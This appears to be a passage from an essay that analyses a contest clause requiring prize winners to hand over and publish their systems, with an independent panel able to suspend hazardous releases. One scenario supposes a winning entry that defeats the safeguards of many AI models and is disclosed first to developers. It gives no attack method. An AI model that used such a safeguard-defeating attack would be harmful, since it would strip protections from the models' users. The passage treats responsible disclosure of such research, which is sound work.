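> Before receiving the prize, the winner will give the organiser the complete winning system and permission to publish it. The organiser will publish it 60 days after confirming the winner, or sooner if the review panel agrees. The panel has three members, named before entries open, who do not work for the sponsor or any entrant. By majority vote, it may suspend publication of all or part of the system, but only if it explains in writing why publication would materially help someone cause serious harm and how waiting would reduce that harm. Commercial value and embarrassment are not grounds for suspension. During a suspension, the winner may not publish the withheld material, and the panel may show it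 to people who can reduce the harm. Each suspension ends after six months unless the panel votes to renew it. The organiser will announce every suspension and its end date. The organiser will pay the winner in full within 30 days of confirming the winner, whatever the panel decides.

The first sentence is there because a winner who already has the money might otherwise refuse to publish. DARPA protected itself in a similar way by collecting the finalists' systems.

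The first example is a harmless entry, a program that solves grid puzzles with a retrained open model. The organiser confirms the win on 1 March and pays by 31 March. The winner's employer asks the panel to suspend the release because a competitor could use the code. The panel refuses because commercial value is not a ground for suspension. It sees no other reason to wait, so it clears the program for release within a week or two. Without early clearance, the organiser would publish on 30 April.

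Suppose the winning entry is an attack that defeats the safeguards of many open and closed models. The winner still receives the money by 31 March. The panel votes two to one to suspend publication of the code and the write-up until 30 October. The panel shows both to the main developers and lets the organiser publish a filter that blocks the attack. The organiser announces the suspension and posts a hash of the files. Attackers can learn even from this announcement that an attack works, so it should not name the affected models.

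By October the closed models have a fix, but many people still run open models that don't. The panel has to vote again. It might extend the suspension to 30 April if the attack would still do serious damage, or let it lapse if similar attacks have appeared elsewhere and secrecy no longer protects anyone. If the panel fails to meet, the organiser publishes. That default gives a reluctant panel a reason to meet, but it is too risky for a contest on dangerous biology, where withheld material should stay private until the panel votes to release it.

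The clause restrains only the winner, so a runner-up with nearly the same attack could publish it the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by making every participant sign a confidentiality agreement before testing begins. A sponsor that expects hazardous entries would have to do the same, and would probably lose some academics, who need to publish.
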